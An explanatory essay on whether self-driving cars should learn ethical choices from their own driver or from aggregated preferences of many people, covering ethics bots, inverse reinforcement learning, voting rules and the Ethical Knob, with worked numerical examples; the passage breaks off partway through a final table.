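# Should an AI learn ethical choices from its own user or from many people?

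## What does it mean for a machine to learn ethical choices from people?

Researchers in machine ethics, a field shared by computer scientists and philosophers, study how to build machines that behave in morally acceptable ways. Some write moral principles into the machine. Others have the machine learn from people, and must then decide which people. The machine can infer its user's moral preferences and act on them, or its designers can combine the preferences and judgments of many people into a single decision or rule, a method researchers call aggregation.

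Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed 18 specialists in automated driving a video of a self-driving car coming up behind a cyclist on a narrow two-way road. The cyclist rides at half the car's speed, and the passenger has a meeting to get to. The other lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids crossing into it. The car can wait, which delays the passenger by 30 seconds for every minute spent behind the bicycle. It can cross the line and give the cyclist plenty of room, at some risk of meeting an oncoming vehicle. Or it can squeeze past inside its own lane, which saves time and avoids oncoming traffic but brings the car close to the cyclist.

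Suppose the car's owner is usually late and passes cyclists closely. A car that copied her would do the same, but one that followed a rule drawn from the whole town would probably wait or swing wide, if most people there would rather lose a minute than frighten a cyclist. But an owner who cycles at weekends may leave more room than the average driver, and in a town where everybody passes close, a car that followed the town's rule would pass close too.

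A driver overtaking a cyclist is very unlikely to hurt anyone, but drivers overtake cyclists very often. Traffic crashes killed 1,166 cyclists in the United States in 2023 and injured about 50,000, and overtaking accounts for a disproportionate share of the severe injuries and deaths, according to *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026).

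### Everyday choices and crash dilemmas

Public discussion of self-driving cars has mostly been about a rarer situation, the crash dilemma, in which the car cannot avoid harm and its action affects who is harmed. For example, a child runs into the road at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or hit the tunnel wall and kill its occupant. Such cases derive from the trolley problem, a philosophical thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

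Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, listed the ways trolley problems are artificial. They allow only two actions, the outcomes are certain, the car has perfect knowledge of its surroundings, and most drivers will never be in a fatal collision, let alone one that leaves time to reflect. He still found them useful for bringing out people's intuitions and exposing bad rules. For example, a car programmed always to maximise safety, if forced to hit one of two motorcyclists, would hit the one wearing a helmet.

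Goodall thinks most of the ethics of self-driving cars lies in ordinary driving, such as where the car sits in its lane and how much space it leaves a pedestrian. He describes a patent in which a car travelling between a large truck and a small car moves towards the small car, because a crash with it would be less severe. Over millions of miles, small cars would have slightly more crashes than trucks, without their drivers' consent. Passing a cyclist involves the same kind of choice. A human driver who misjudges the gap affects one cyclist, but software repeats the same gap everywhere it runs, so a small imbalance in risk injures a number of people.

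A machine could learn how drivers pass cyclists from everyday commutes. But hardly anyone has faced a crash dilemma, so researchers who want data have to ask people about imaginary ones, as the Moral Machine website did with more than a million visitors.

### Principles written in, or conduct learned

*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) divided the field into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, which are now the usual terms. In a top-down system, programmers encode principles that people already hold. For the cyclist, these might be "never cross a double line" and "never pass with less than a metre and a half of clearance". In a bottom-up system, designers supply examples of good conduct and a learning program finds the pattern in them. A hybrid system combines the two, so programmers might fix the minimum clearance and let the car learn how long to wait before passing.

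Top-down systems behave predictably, and *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) says they are generally easier to verify than learned ones, partly because engineers can check them with established methods for proving things about programs. One difficulty is getting the principles into the machine. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, notes that human moral knowledge is rarely detailed enough for concrete cases, so programmers must interpret it and may lose or distort some of it. Rules also conflict. On the narrow road, a car that may not cross the line or pass close to the bicycle has to stay behind it for as long as the road stays narrow, so a third rule against holding up traffic would contradict the other two.

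According to the same survey, learning can also fail because the machine picks up the wrong rule or doesn't extend the right one to cases missing from its examples. A car trained on confident adult cyclists, for example, could leave a wobbling child only as much room as it would leave an adult.

Researchers turned to learning anyway, mainly because nobody could state the principles in an agreed and exact form. Allen, Wallach and Smit observed in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) that engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but that moral behaviour has no clear specification. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues called the lack of a formal statement of true ethical principles arguably the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions. A 2026 review, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, still finds no universally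 accepted moral framework that could guide a self-driving car.

The same gap makes ethical machines hard to test. Tolmeijer and colleagues compare the problem with image recognition, where a picture either contains a giraffe or doesn't, so a program's answer is right or wrong. There is no such uncontroversial fact about the right way to pass a cyclist. Learning from people lets a designer go ahead without settling what the right way is, but the disagreement then becomes one about whom to learn from. Defenders of written principles also object that something being the case does not mean it ought to be, an older objection that *Ethical Decision Making in Multi Agent Systems* (2025) states briefly.

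### Two early proposals

Two short position papers developed the idea of settling such choices by combining people's views. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) reviewed the main schools of Western moral thought and found a practical fault in each. Rules about duties are easy to implement but may be rigid. Calculating the best consequences is complex and may go wrong. Virtue is opaque, and training a machine in it would need a teacher whose criterion nobody knows. They also saw a deeper difficulty with all three approaches. A machine told "don't kill" needs a rich understanding of its situation before it can tell which movements, such as a turn of the steering wheel, would count as killing.

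They then looked to voting theory, where participants state their preferences over a set of options and a procedure picks a winner. They left open whether ethical principles could enter such a system as the preferences of one more "dummy" participant or need separate treatment, and whether individual and collective principles should have different models. Because adding up preferences alone may produce an outcome that respects no ethical principle, they wanted principles to act as constraints on the participants' preferences.

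A year later Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed training a program on people's judgments of moral dilemmas. The program would not have to establish who was right. Its designers could give it the values of a particular individual or group, or they could aggregate the values of many people, for instance by letting models of each person's values vote. The paper gives the individual option only a clause, but it argues for aggregation on the grounds that one person's moral mistakes cancel out when many people's views are combined. This is true of mistakes that differ from person to person, but if most drivers undervalue cyclists in the same way, averaging over more drivers will not remove the error.

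Both options soon had concrete designs. The "ethics bot" was a program that would infer one owner's moral preferences and pass them to the owner's machines. Noothigattu and colleagues designed a four-step voting system for learning from many people.

### How choices become numbers

A program can learn from people's choices only if they are in a form it can calculate with. Designers first describe each possible outcome as a list of features, the measurable facts that might matter morally. For the cyclist, three features are enough: minutes of delay, added risk of death for the cyclist, and added risk of death for the passenger. In a crash dilemma, the features might instead be the number of people in danger and who was at fault.

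A preference vector is a list of weights, one for each feature, used to score outcomes as a given person would. The program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and picks the outcome with the highest score. The table below applies two invented vectors to the narrow road. One unit of risk is a one-in-100-million chance of death. The hurried owner's vector subtracts 1 point for each minute of delay, 1 point for each unit of risk to herself, and 0.05 points for each unit of risk to the cyclist. The population's vector also subtracts 1 point for each minute of delay, but it subtracts 0.4 points for each unit of risk to either person.

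| Option | Delay (minutes) | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger | Owner's score | Population's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Cross the line, wide gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.05 | −0.8 |
| Stay in lane, narrow gap | 0 | 8 | 0 | −0.4 | −3.2 |

Given the same facts, the owner's car squeezes past the cyclist and the population's car swings wide. The population's weights are close to what US government figures imply. Goodall reports that the US Department of Transportation valued an hour of travel time at $13.30 and the prevention of one death at $9.4 million. At those values, a one-in-100-million chance of death is worth about 9 cents, or 25 seconds of one passenger's time, which is roughly the 0.4 in the example. Under the owner's weights, the cyclist's risk is worth 3 seconds.

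Few people could state their own weights, so researchers often use pairwise comparisons, questions in which a person picks the better of two outcomes. If someone would rather wait two minutes than take the narrow gap, eight units of risk to the cyclist matter more to her than two minutes, so her weight on a unit of risk must be above 0.25. Asking her about a longer wait or a wider gap narrows the range further. The method assumes that people answer consistently, but Conitzer and colleagues warn that the wording of a dilemma, or even its place in a series, can change the answer.

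When many people disagree, a voting rule can turn their rankings of the options into a winner. Different rules can pick different winners, so the designers still have to choose a rule after collecting everyone's rankings. Suppose 100 residents rank the three ways of dealing with the cyclist. Forty put waiting first, then the wide gap, then the narrow one. Thirty-five put the narrow gap first, then the wide one, then waiting. The other 25 put the wide gap first, then waiting, then the narrow gap. Under plurality, which counts only first places, waiting wins with 40 votes. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so the wide gap wins with 125 points against 105 for waiting.

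### Behaviour, preference and judgment

The owner's data could record any of three things about her. Her behaviour is what she does at the wheel, including what she does from habit or because she is looking at the radio. Her preference is what she would choose for herself if she compared the outcomes. Her considered moral judgment is what she thinks, on reflection, that any driver ought to do. A program that observes her driving records only her behaviour and has to infer the other two. A questionnaire can record her preferences or her judgments, depending on whether the question is "which would you choose?" or "which is right?"

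Some of the specialists whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed distinguished what would happen behind the cyclist from what should happen. Several predicted that the human would take the wheel and overtake to be on time. When discussing what the car should do, they spoke more of shared concerns such as road safety and emissions. Even then, most of those who gave a view favoured overtaking, even if it meant crossing the line, partly because a car that hangs close behind a bicycle unsettles the rider. Only one, the sole expert in the law of automated vehicles, said that the car should stay behind. With only 18 interviews, these views are illustrations, and the counts are weak evidence.

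The evidence of a split between people's preferences and their moral judgments is stronger for crash dilemmas. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, found across six online studies that people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted others to buy them, but would prefer to ride in cars that protect passengers at all costs. A car that learned such a person's preference would do the opposite of one that learned her judgment, though both could fairly be said to have learned from her.

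### Data, control and consequences

Arguments about whether a car should learn from its owner or from everyone often fail to distinguish whose choices supply the data, whose rule governs the machine, and who bears the consequences. With a music recommender, the user usually fills all three roles, so hardly anyone objects when it learns from that user alone. When a car learns from its owner, her choices supply the data and her rule governs the car, but much of the risk falls on cyclists who supplied no data and had no say in the rule.

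Other combinations are possible. A manufacturer could record one exemplary driver and install her habits in every car it sells, so that one person's data would govern everyone. It could also survey a million people and use the results as a default that each owner may change, which would leave control with the owner. An argument for learning from many people is therefore not enough to justify a rule that owners cannot change.

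A machine can take a person's interests into account without giving that person control over how much they count, as *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) shows. In its simulation, a car overtaking a cyclist keeps a running score between 0 and 1 for the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker. The driver's score falls once the car has been stuck behind the bicycle for too long, the cyclist's falls when the car comes too near or follows closely for too long, and the policymaker's falls as the car crosses the centre line. If any score drops below its threshold, the car plans a new path. The designers drew on earlier studies of drivers and cyclists to choose what to measure, but they set the thresholds and decided how steeply each score falls themselves.

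Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) asked whether a good robot should rush to a stranger's aid if that delays its owner's tasks, and whether the owner should control this setting. In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) distinguish subjective preferences from the ethical boundaries that take priority over them. A driver may want to get home as fast as possible, but laws and social norms limit how far she may act on that preference. Which route to take can be hers to decide. How much room to leave a cyclist seems more like a matter for the ethical boundary, because a mistake could hurt someone else. But Rossi and Mattei leave open who should draw that boundary, and relying on a population's answers is only one option. If most of the people who answered were drivers, their data may reflect the cyclist's interests little better than the owner's data would.

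## How could a car learn ethics from one driver?

In *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni introduced the ethics bot, a program that would infer one person's moral preferences from thousands of records of what she has done, including files on her own computer. It would then instruct her machines, such as her car, to follow those preferences. The Etzionis compared the bot to software that infers what shoppers want so that companies can aim advertising at them. The car would only carry out the bot's instructions, without reasoning about ethics or adopting a moral philosophy.

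Suppose the bot finds that a woman buys recycled paper, drives a Prius, gives money to the Sierra Club (an American environmental group) and never buys Styrofoam cups. It would conclude that she cares a lot about the environment. It would then have her driverless car buy only environmentally friendly fuel, run the air conditioning only in hot weather, and turn off the engine at stops.

Etzioni and Etzioni's example of an ethics bot already in use was the Nest thermostat, which more than a million people had owned by then. It records for a week how warm a household keeps its home, then reproduces those temperatures when its motion sensor detects somebody and saves energy when the house is empty. They count it as a very simple ethics bot because it lets each household be as careful with energy as it wants to be.

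The thermostat's task is much easier than the car's. It records the temperatures people set and then sets the temperature itself, so whether they keep the house cool to help the climate or to save money doesn't matter. The bot in the car has to identify a motive and apply it to choices it has never observed. For example, an owner who bought a Prius because it is cheap to run, rather than to help the climate, may not want to pay extra for cleaner fuel.

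Etzioni and Etzioni accept that a driver could tell a car some of her preferences through settings, and mention that Tesla let owners choose how far their car stays behind the one in front. But they cite research on retirement saving, organ donation and consumer technology in which most people kept the default option, even when the choice was a simple yes or no. If a car had dozens of ethical settings, most owners would probably leave them alone and keep the manufacturer's values. An ethics bot wouldn't require owners to choose settings, but somebody would still have to decide what the car does before the bot has enough data. Etzioni and Etzioni described ethics bots as a research agenda.

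### From driving to preferences

A program can learn from what a driver does in two main ways. In imitation learning, engineers train it on pairs of situations and actions until it can predict what she would do next. If she usually brakes 40 metres before a junction, so will the car. Engineers don't need a theory of what she wants, but the car tends to drive badly in situations that she rarely met. If it drifts slightly towards the verge, it has few examples of how to recover because she was seldom in that position, and small errors can build up.

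The alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, were the first to state formally. It treats the person's behaviour as an attempt to get a high score under some unknown formula, called a reward function, and tries to find the formula. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They gave driving as an example of a task in which people find it hard to write down how they trade one aim against another. For passing a cyclist, a small reward function might be:

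reward = *a* × speed + *b* × gap to the car ahead + *c* × distance from the cyclist

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* make up the driver's preference vector. The program starts with a guess at them, works out how a car would drive to maximise the resulting reward, and compares that with how she drove. If the simulated car passes closer than she does, the program raises *c* and tries again. Many versions also allow for lapses by assuming that she sometimes picks a worse option, but less often the lower it scores. The program can then apply the final weights on roads she has never driven, which is the method's main attraction for anyone who wants to build an ethics bot.

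### Why the same driving fits different values

Suppose the driver often passes cyclists while another car is ahead of her. The table lists three ways of passing, with invented numbers, and their scores under two reward functions. Both functions give one point for each kilometre per hour of speed. The "gap" function also gives 10 points for each second between her and the car ahead, while the "cyclist" function instead gives 20 points for each metre between her and the cyclist.

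| Way of passing | Speed (km/h) | Gap to car ahead (seconds) | Distance from cyclist (metres) | "Gap" score | "Cyclist" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50 | 1 | 0.8 | 60 | 66 |
| Medium | 45 | 2 | 1.5 | 65 | 75 |
| Slow | 30 | 3 | 1.8 | 60 | 66 |

If she always passes at medium speed, both functions fit her driving perfectly, and a thousand more passes under the same conditions would not distinguish them. When there is no car ahead, only speed counts in the "gap" function, so a car using it passes at 50 km/h and leaves the cyclist 80 centimetres, while a car using the "cyclist" function still leaves a metre and a half.

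Ng and Russell recognised that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A function that gives every action zero points fits any behaviour. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch confirmed that even perfect information about a person's best choices does not determine her reward function. They also showed that observing her in sufficiently different environments can determine it, under certain assumptions about how she chooses. In the example, a few drives on an empty road would be enough.

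How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the program is for. Abbeel and Ng showed that their method performs nearly as well as the person it learns from, judged by her own standard, even if it never finds her true reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is enough for imitating a person, but that learning what she values requires inferring her real preferences. The ethics bot needs those real preferences whenever it applies a preference from one part of her life to another.

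People also often fail to do what they want, a problem that collecting data on more roads does not solve. A driver who passes one metre from cyclists may care little about them, or she may have been running late all month, have learned to drive in a narrower car, or be unable to judge where the left side of her car is. A program that allows for random lapses will average out an occasional bad pass, but if she misjudges the width of her car every day, it will treat the error as a preference.

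Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns her wishes into actions and includes all her biases and limits. They proved that no amount of observation can separate the two without further assumptions. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function, there is some planner that would have produced exactly those actions.

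Choosing the simplest explanation of a driver's behavior isn't enough to identify the driver's values. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that some of the simplest explanations are absurd, and that any sensible explanation has a rival of similar simplicity with the values reversed. For example, a driver who wants to avoid cyclists and is good at it behaves just like one who wants to hit them and is hopeless at it. The driving data fit both explanations, so we reject the second because of what we already think about people.

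I think this is less damaging in practice than it sounds because, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, people often agree about who is being irrational. Designers can build in assumptions based on that agreement.

A car taught by one driver also depends on its designers' views of what drivers want and what mistakes they make. Those views will never be entirely accurate. Skalse and Abate report earlier experiments in which a mistaken model of human behaviour led to large errors in the reward inferred from that behaviour, though the errors shrank as the model improved.

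### Experiments with personalised cars

Researchers have found that people do not always want a car to drive the way they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove in a simulator and later rode as passengers in four simulated cars. One car drove in the student's own style, one aggressively, one defensively, and one like another participant. The students did not know that their own style was included. On the whole, they preferred a more defensive style than their own. They also tended to prefer whichever style they believed was theirs, but on each task between 46% and 67% of them misidentified their own style.

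This study was small and offered only four styles, but a larger survey had a similar result. Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) describes research at Florida Atlantic University in which most of 352 participants wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. Other studies have found that drivers prefer a car that drives as they do, so the question remains open.

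One way around this difficulty is to learn from the driver's corrections while the car is driving itself. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) tested this with a system that controls a car's speed. The team, led by the carmaker Porsche, assumed that people react late and then overcorrect. So when a driver presses a pedal, the system starts the speed change earlier on the next drive and sets the new speed halfway between the driver's and its own.

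Forty-three regular users of driver assistance drove a simulated 4.5-kilometre country road, first with the ordinary system and then with the one that learned. They spent 54.7% of their driving time correcting the ordinary system and 23.0% correcting the learning system, and their average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because everyone used the systems in the same order. The learning system also learned from accidental inputs, which drivers found difficult and irritating to undo.

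Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, tried to reproduce a driver's whole style. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background and habits, then drove 20 simulated scenarios, including overtaking and pedestrian crossings. The program learned to connect each person's profile with their driving. The researchers reported results for four drivers, two of whom were not in the training data. When they sorted the program's simulated drives by style, 83% to 92% were assigned to the right driver's group, compared with 25% to 58% for an earlier method. Ten evaluators rated the likeness between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10. Each group contained drivers with similar styles, so the sorting test is better evidence that the program matched the right type of driver than that it matched the right individual. The test also used only 12 routes per driver.

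The same program responds to remarks such as "I'm in a rush" by changing the weights on safety, efficiency and comfort. In tests that stopped at the first collision, it succeeded on 67.4% of routes under aggressive instructions and 71.6% under conservative ones. A single safety term covers every risky encounter, so the weights cannot distinguish a passenger's concern for herself from her concern for a cyclist. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces driving style further, to one number for aggressiveness. A driver who is fast on motorways but patient behind bicycles could get the same number as one who is moderately aggressive everywhere. These systems can make a car feel familiar to its owner, but none of the experiments tested whether it had learned her moral preferences.

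### How much a lifetime of driving can teach

Crash dilemmas are a harder case, because a driver almost never faces one. Etzioni and Etzioni cite US figures for 2013 of 77 injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and conclude that a car would have to follow a person for "several lifetimes" to learn ethics from such events. For deaths, that is far too low. Someone who drives 13,500 miles a year for 60 years covers 810,000 miles, which at the 2013 rate works out to about 0.009 deaths, or one death in 113 driving lifetimes.

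Newer figures hardly change the result. Licensed drivers averaged 13,735 miles in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation’s Highways 2026* (2026). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 death rate at 1.10 per 100 million miles. Together these give one death in about 110 lifetimes. *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first three months of 2026, which would mean one death in about 123 lifetimes. Injuries are far more common, at roughly one in every 1.6 lifetimes at the 2013 rate. But most crashes involve no choice between victims, so the wait for a real crash dilemma would be longer than any of these figures.

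Ordinary driving provides much more data. A person who passes two cyclists a week will pass more than 6,000 in 60 years. That is plenty for a program to learn how much room she leaves, and how this varies with her speed and the road's width. It could learn her preferred routes, her acceleration and her patience in traffic even sooner.

Her record still cannot show whether she leaves cyclists enough room. In the narrow road example, squeezing past a cyclist carried an eight-in-100-million risk of killing him. If she took that risk on all 6,000 occasions, the chance that anyone died would be about one in 2,000. She would almost certainly finish her driving life believing that her passes were safe, and a program that learned only from her would have no evidence that they weren't. The program would have to learn the risk from the crash records of many drivers.

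A program could handle crash dilemmas by extrapolating from the weights it inferred in ordinary traffic, but the result would depend on whether it had picked the right reward function from all those that fit the owner's driving. It could also question the owner about imaginary crashes. Etzioni and Etzioni would instead let chance decide who is harmed in such cases and have no-fault insurance compensate the victims.

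### The owner's values on a public road

The best argument for learning from one driver is that many choices are hers to make. If she prefers the slow road along the river, or a warm car with the air conditioning off, it is hard to see why a majority of strangers should overrule her. Her data may also contain local knowledge. In earlier work, the Porsche team found that drivers kept correcting the car at a few particular bends but accepted what it did at similar ones. A driver who always slows at one gateway may know that children run out of it, and a rule averaged over a country would not reflect that.

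Supporters can also argue that the arrangement makes responsibility clear. Etzioni and Etzioni regard cars as tools and want humans to remain the moral agents. If a car acts on its owner's values, she is an identifiable person who can answer for them. This argument is stronger for a setting she chose than for a rule that a program inferred without telling her. Many drivers in the Porsche study complained that the car did not explain what it had learned. A bot could show the owner its conclusions and ask her to confirm them, but the default effect would return if she approved everything without reading it.

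Copied bad habits are a more serious problem. Etzioni and Etzioni consider an owner who speeds in school zones, and answer that the bot would decide only what the law leaves open. But a designer has to build that limit in. The ordinary Porsche system never exceeded the speed limit, but the learning version could. It cautiously moved only halfway toward the driver's speed after each correction, but each new speed became the starting point for the next drive, so repeated corrections would bring it close to the speed she wanted. If she kept pressing the pedal to hold 70 km/h in a 50 zone, the car would choose about 60 on the next drive, then 65, then 67.5.

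A legal limit would prevent this, but would not protect people from everything an owner may lawfully do. In one of the Etzionis' examples, the law requires cars to yield to pedestrians, and the bot decides whether to barely comply or leave a wider margin. An inconsiderate owner's car would barely comply, and the pedestrian, like the cyclist on the narrow road, would have no say.

The bot would also need a lot of private information. Donations, shopping and personal files can reveal someone's politics, religion or health. A company that stored them to decide how a car should buy fuel would hold far more data than the task seems to justify. Learning only from pedal and steering inputs is less intrusive, although a record of where a driver brakes also shows where she goes.

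Finally, many cars have more than one user. Two parents who share a car may pass cyclists very differently, and a program that pooled their driving would produce a style that matched neither. Lionel Robert, a researcher at the University of Michigan School of Information, imagines a shared self-driving car that contacts each rider's phone and updates its driving style to suit. That would solve the problem for a rider travelling alone, but the room the car gave a cyclist would depend on who was riding in it, and a rider who had never learned to drive would have no style to load.

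## Should each owner decide how the car treats other people?

An owner could tell her car how to behave instead of using an ethics bot. A personal ethics setting lets each owner or passenger choose how the car weighs lives and risks, while a mandatory ethics setting requires every car to follow the same rule. The choice between them affects everyday driving, including how cars pass cyclists, but most of the dispute has been about crash dilemmas in which the passenger may have to die.

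### The Ethical Knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, proposed a knob with three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its own passengers to save other people. In impartial mode, it gives everyone the same importance and takes the option with the fewest deaths, settling ties by a default or at random. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers, however many other people die. The passenger could turn the knob before each journey, for instance to protect a child on board.

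The knob has no effect when the passenger is safe either way. If the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, Contissa and colleagues would have it hit the one. So even their personal setting contains a mandatory rule, and the passenger chooses only how much she counts compared with everyone else.

Three positions are enough if the car knows exactly who will die. A real car would have only probabilities, so there is also a continuous version. The knob's position, from 0 to 1, is the weight on the passenger's life, and the rest of the 1 goes to the other person. The car then compares its options with a simple formula:

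cost of an action = weight of the person at risk × probability of that person's death

The table applies it to a car that can either swerve, which endangers the passenger, or go straight, which endangers someone on the road.

| Weight on passenger | Weight on other person | Passenger's risk if car swerves | Other person's risk if car goes straight | Cost of swerving | Cost of going straight | Car's choice |
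|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerve |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.28 | Go straight |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerve |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.095 | 0.05 | Go straight |

In the first two rows, the passenger values her life one and a half times as much as the other person's. The car still swerves when going straight would give the other person a 0.9 chance of dying. When that chance is 0.7, the car goes straight, even though swerving would be less likely to kill someone. With equal weights, it would swerve in both cases.

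The knob sets how much weight the car gives its passenger's risk relative to another person's. At 0.6, the car puts its passenger at risk only if that spares the other person more than 1.5 times as much risk. At 0.95, the threshold is 19 times, so the car in the last row kills a pedestrian for certain rather than run a 10% risk of killing its passenger. The hurried owner on the narrow road gave her own risk 20 times the weight of the cyclist's, which would put her knob at about 0.95. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept such a setting.

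When more people are involved, the car multiplies each cost by the number of people who bear it. But adding up costs is itself a moral choice. The philosopher Derek Leben would instead have the car protect whoever is worst off. Suppose that going straight gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60% chance. Adding up the costs favours going straight, because the expected number of deaths is 0.9 rather than 1.8. Leben's rule favours swerving, because nobody then faces a risk above 60%. Contissa and colleagues find that hard to accept, since a person who did not know which of the four she would be has a 45% chance of dying if the car swerves and 22.5% if it goes straight. The passenger cannot choose between these two rules by turning the knob, so somebody else has to.

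### Who answers for the setting?

The case for the knob is partly legal. A human driver who hits pedestrians to save her own life may be able to plead necessity. The details vary between countries, but this defence generally excuses a person who responds proportionately to a serious danger that she did not create and cannot otherwise avoid. Contissa and colleagues think it can cover a driver who saves herself by killing several other people.

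A programmer who writes the same choice into the car is not in danger, and lawyers disagree about whether such a person can plead necessity on someone else's behalf. Contissa and colleagues think no legal system would let a programmer decide in advance to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger. With a knob, the passenger whose life is at stake makes the choice, so the defence may apply again. She might still have to pay compensation, and her insurer would presumably charge more for an egoistic setting.

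This argument weakens as the setting becomes more extreme. Contissa and colleagues describe a passenger who values her life 99 times as much as anyone else's. Her car would stay on a course certain to kill a pedestrian rather than swerve and expose her to a 2% risk of death, even though swerving would probably kill nobody. They question whether the legal defence of necessity could excuse that, and leave courts or regulators to decide how selfish a setting can be.

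Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, had already objected that an ethics setting only moves responsibility from the manufacturer to the customer. If the customer foresees that her setting may injure someone, the injury may in an important sense be premeditated. An owner who chooses 0.95 has time to consider whom that setting might kill, while a driver in the tunnel has a fraction of a second to react.

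The law often treats letting someone die more leniently than killing, which can benefit a driver who stays on course. Contissa and colleagues concede that a passenger who sets a knob beforehand cannot benefit in this way, because she has chosen the outcome whether the car swerves or not. It is hard to see why choosing in advance should remove that protection but leave her necessity defence intact. A manufacturer that let customers select an illegal setting would also share the liability.

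Responsibility becomes harder to trace if nobody chooses the car's ethical setting. In *A genetic approach to the Ethical Knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) simulated cars that learn their own setting from collisions, as a compromise between the passengers' preferences and social values. A passenger in such a car would have foreseen less of what it did than one who chose the setting herself, but she could also less easily claim the choice as her own.

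### Is it the passenger's decision to make?

The philosopher Jason Millar, who invented the tunnel problem, defends personal settings on moral grounds. He argues that a machine can act as a moral proxy, making a moral choice on someone's behalf, and that designers should leave such choices to users where they reasonably can. Quartz's *Should your driverless car kill you to save a child* makes the same case by comparing the car to a hospital. Doctors leave the decision to have chemotherapy to the cancer patient because it is her life. The tunnel problem is also an end-of-life decision with no correct answer, so a company that makes it for the driver treats her paternalistically.

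The argument for letting owners decide applies to generous drivers as well as selfish ones. Someone who would rather die than run over a child has good reason to resent a car that saves her by hitting one.

But the comparison with medicine holds only for the risk to the driver. Unlike a patient who refuses chemotherapy and risks her own life, a driver who selects the egoistic mode risks the life of the child, who has not consented. If people have the right to decide because they may die, the child has that right too. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre points out that Millar does not think every setting is acceptable. If some settings are ruled out, somebody has to set limits that are mandatory for all drivers.

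### The prisoner's dilemma

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller replied that personal settings would be bad even for the people who chose them. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if they had all cooperated. *Autonomous cars*, Pan's (2022) slides on their paper, gives their example of three people in two cars, where each person is equally likely to be in either car. If the cars minimise deaths, an average of one person dies in a dilemma. If each car protects its own occupants, the average is 1.5.

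The table shows one person's chance of dying, calculated before she knows where she will sit. It assumes that two people share a car, the third rides alone, the occupants of one car have to die, and each car is equally likely to be the one that decides. If the pair's car decides, it sacrifices the person riding alone, whether it is selfish or minimises deaths. If the other car decides, it sacrifices its own occupant if it minimises deaths and the pair if it is selfish.

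| | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else protects themselves |
|---|---|---|
| She minimises deaths | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| She protects herself | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |

She is safer with the selfish setting whatever the others do. The same is true for each of them, but once everyone has switched, her risk is one in two instead of one in three. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, writes that Gogoll and Müller expect this to happen gradually, as people who began with the cooperative setting realise that selfish owners are taking advantage of them. They propose that the state impose one rule on all manufacturers: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

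The result depends on everyone being equally likely to sit in each seat. Someone who always rides alone would die in all of these dilemmas under the mandatory rule, but in only half of them if all the cars were selfish.

The assumption is even less realistic when pedestrians are involved. Suppose a car with one passenger must either hit a barrier and kill her or go straight and kill ten pedestrians. The next table shows the risk for four invented people if each is in such a dilemma.

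| Person | Chance of being the passenger | Risk if cars minimise deaths | Risk if cars protect passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child who never rides in a car | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Someone equally likely to be any of the 11 people | 1 in 11 | 9% | 91% |
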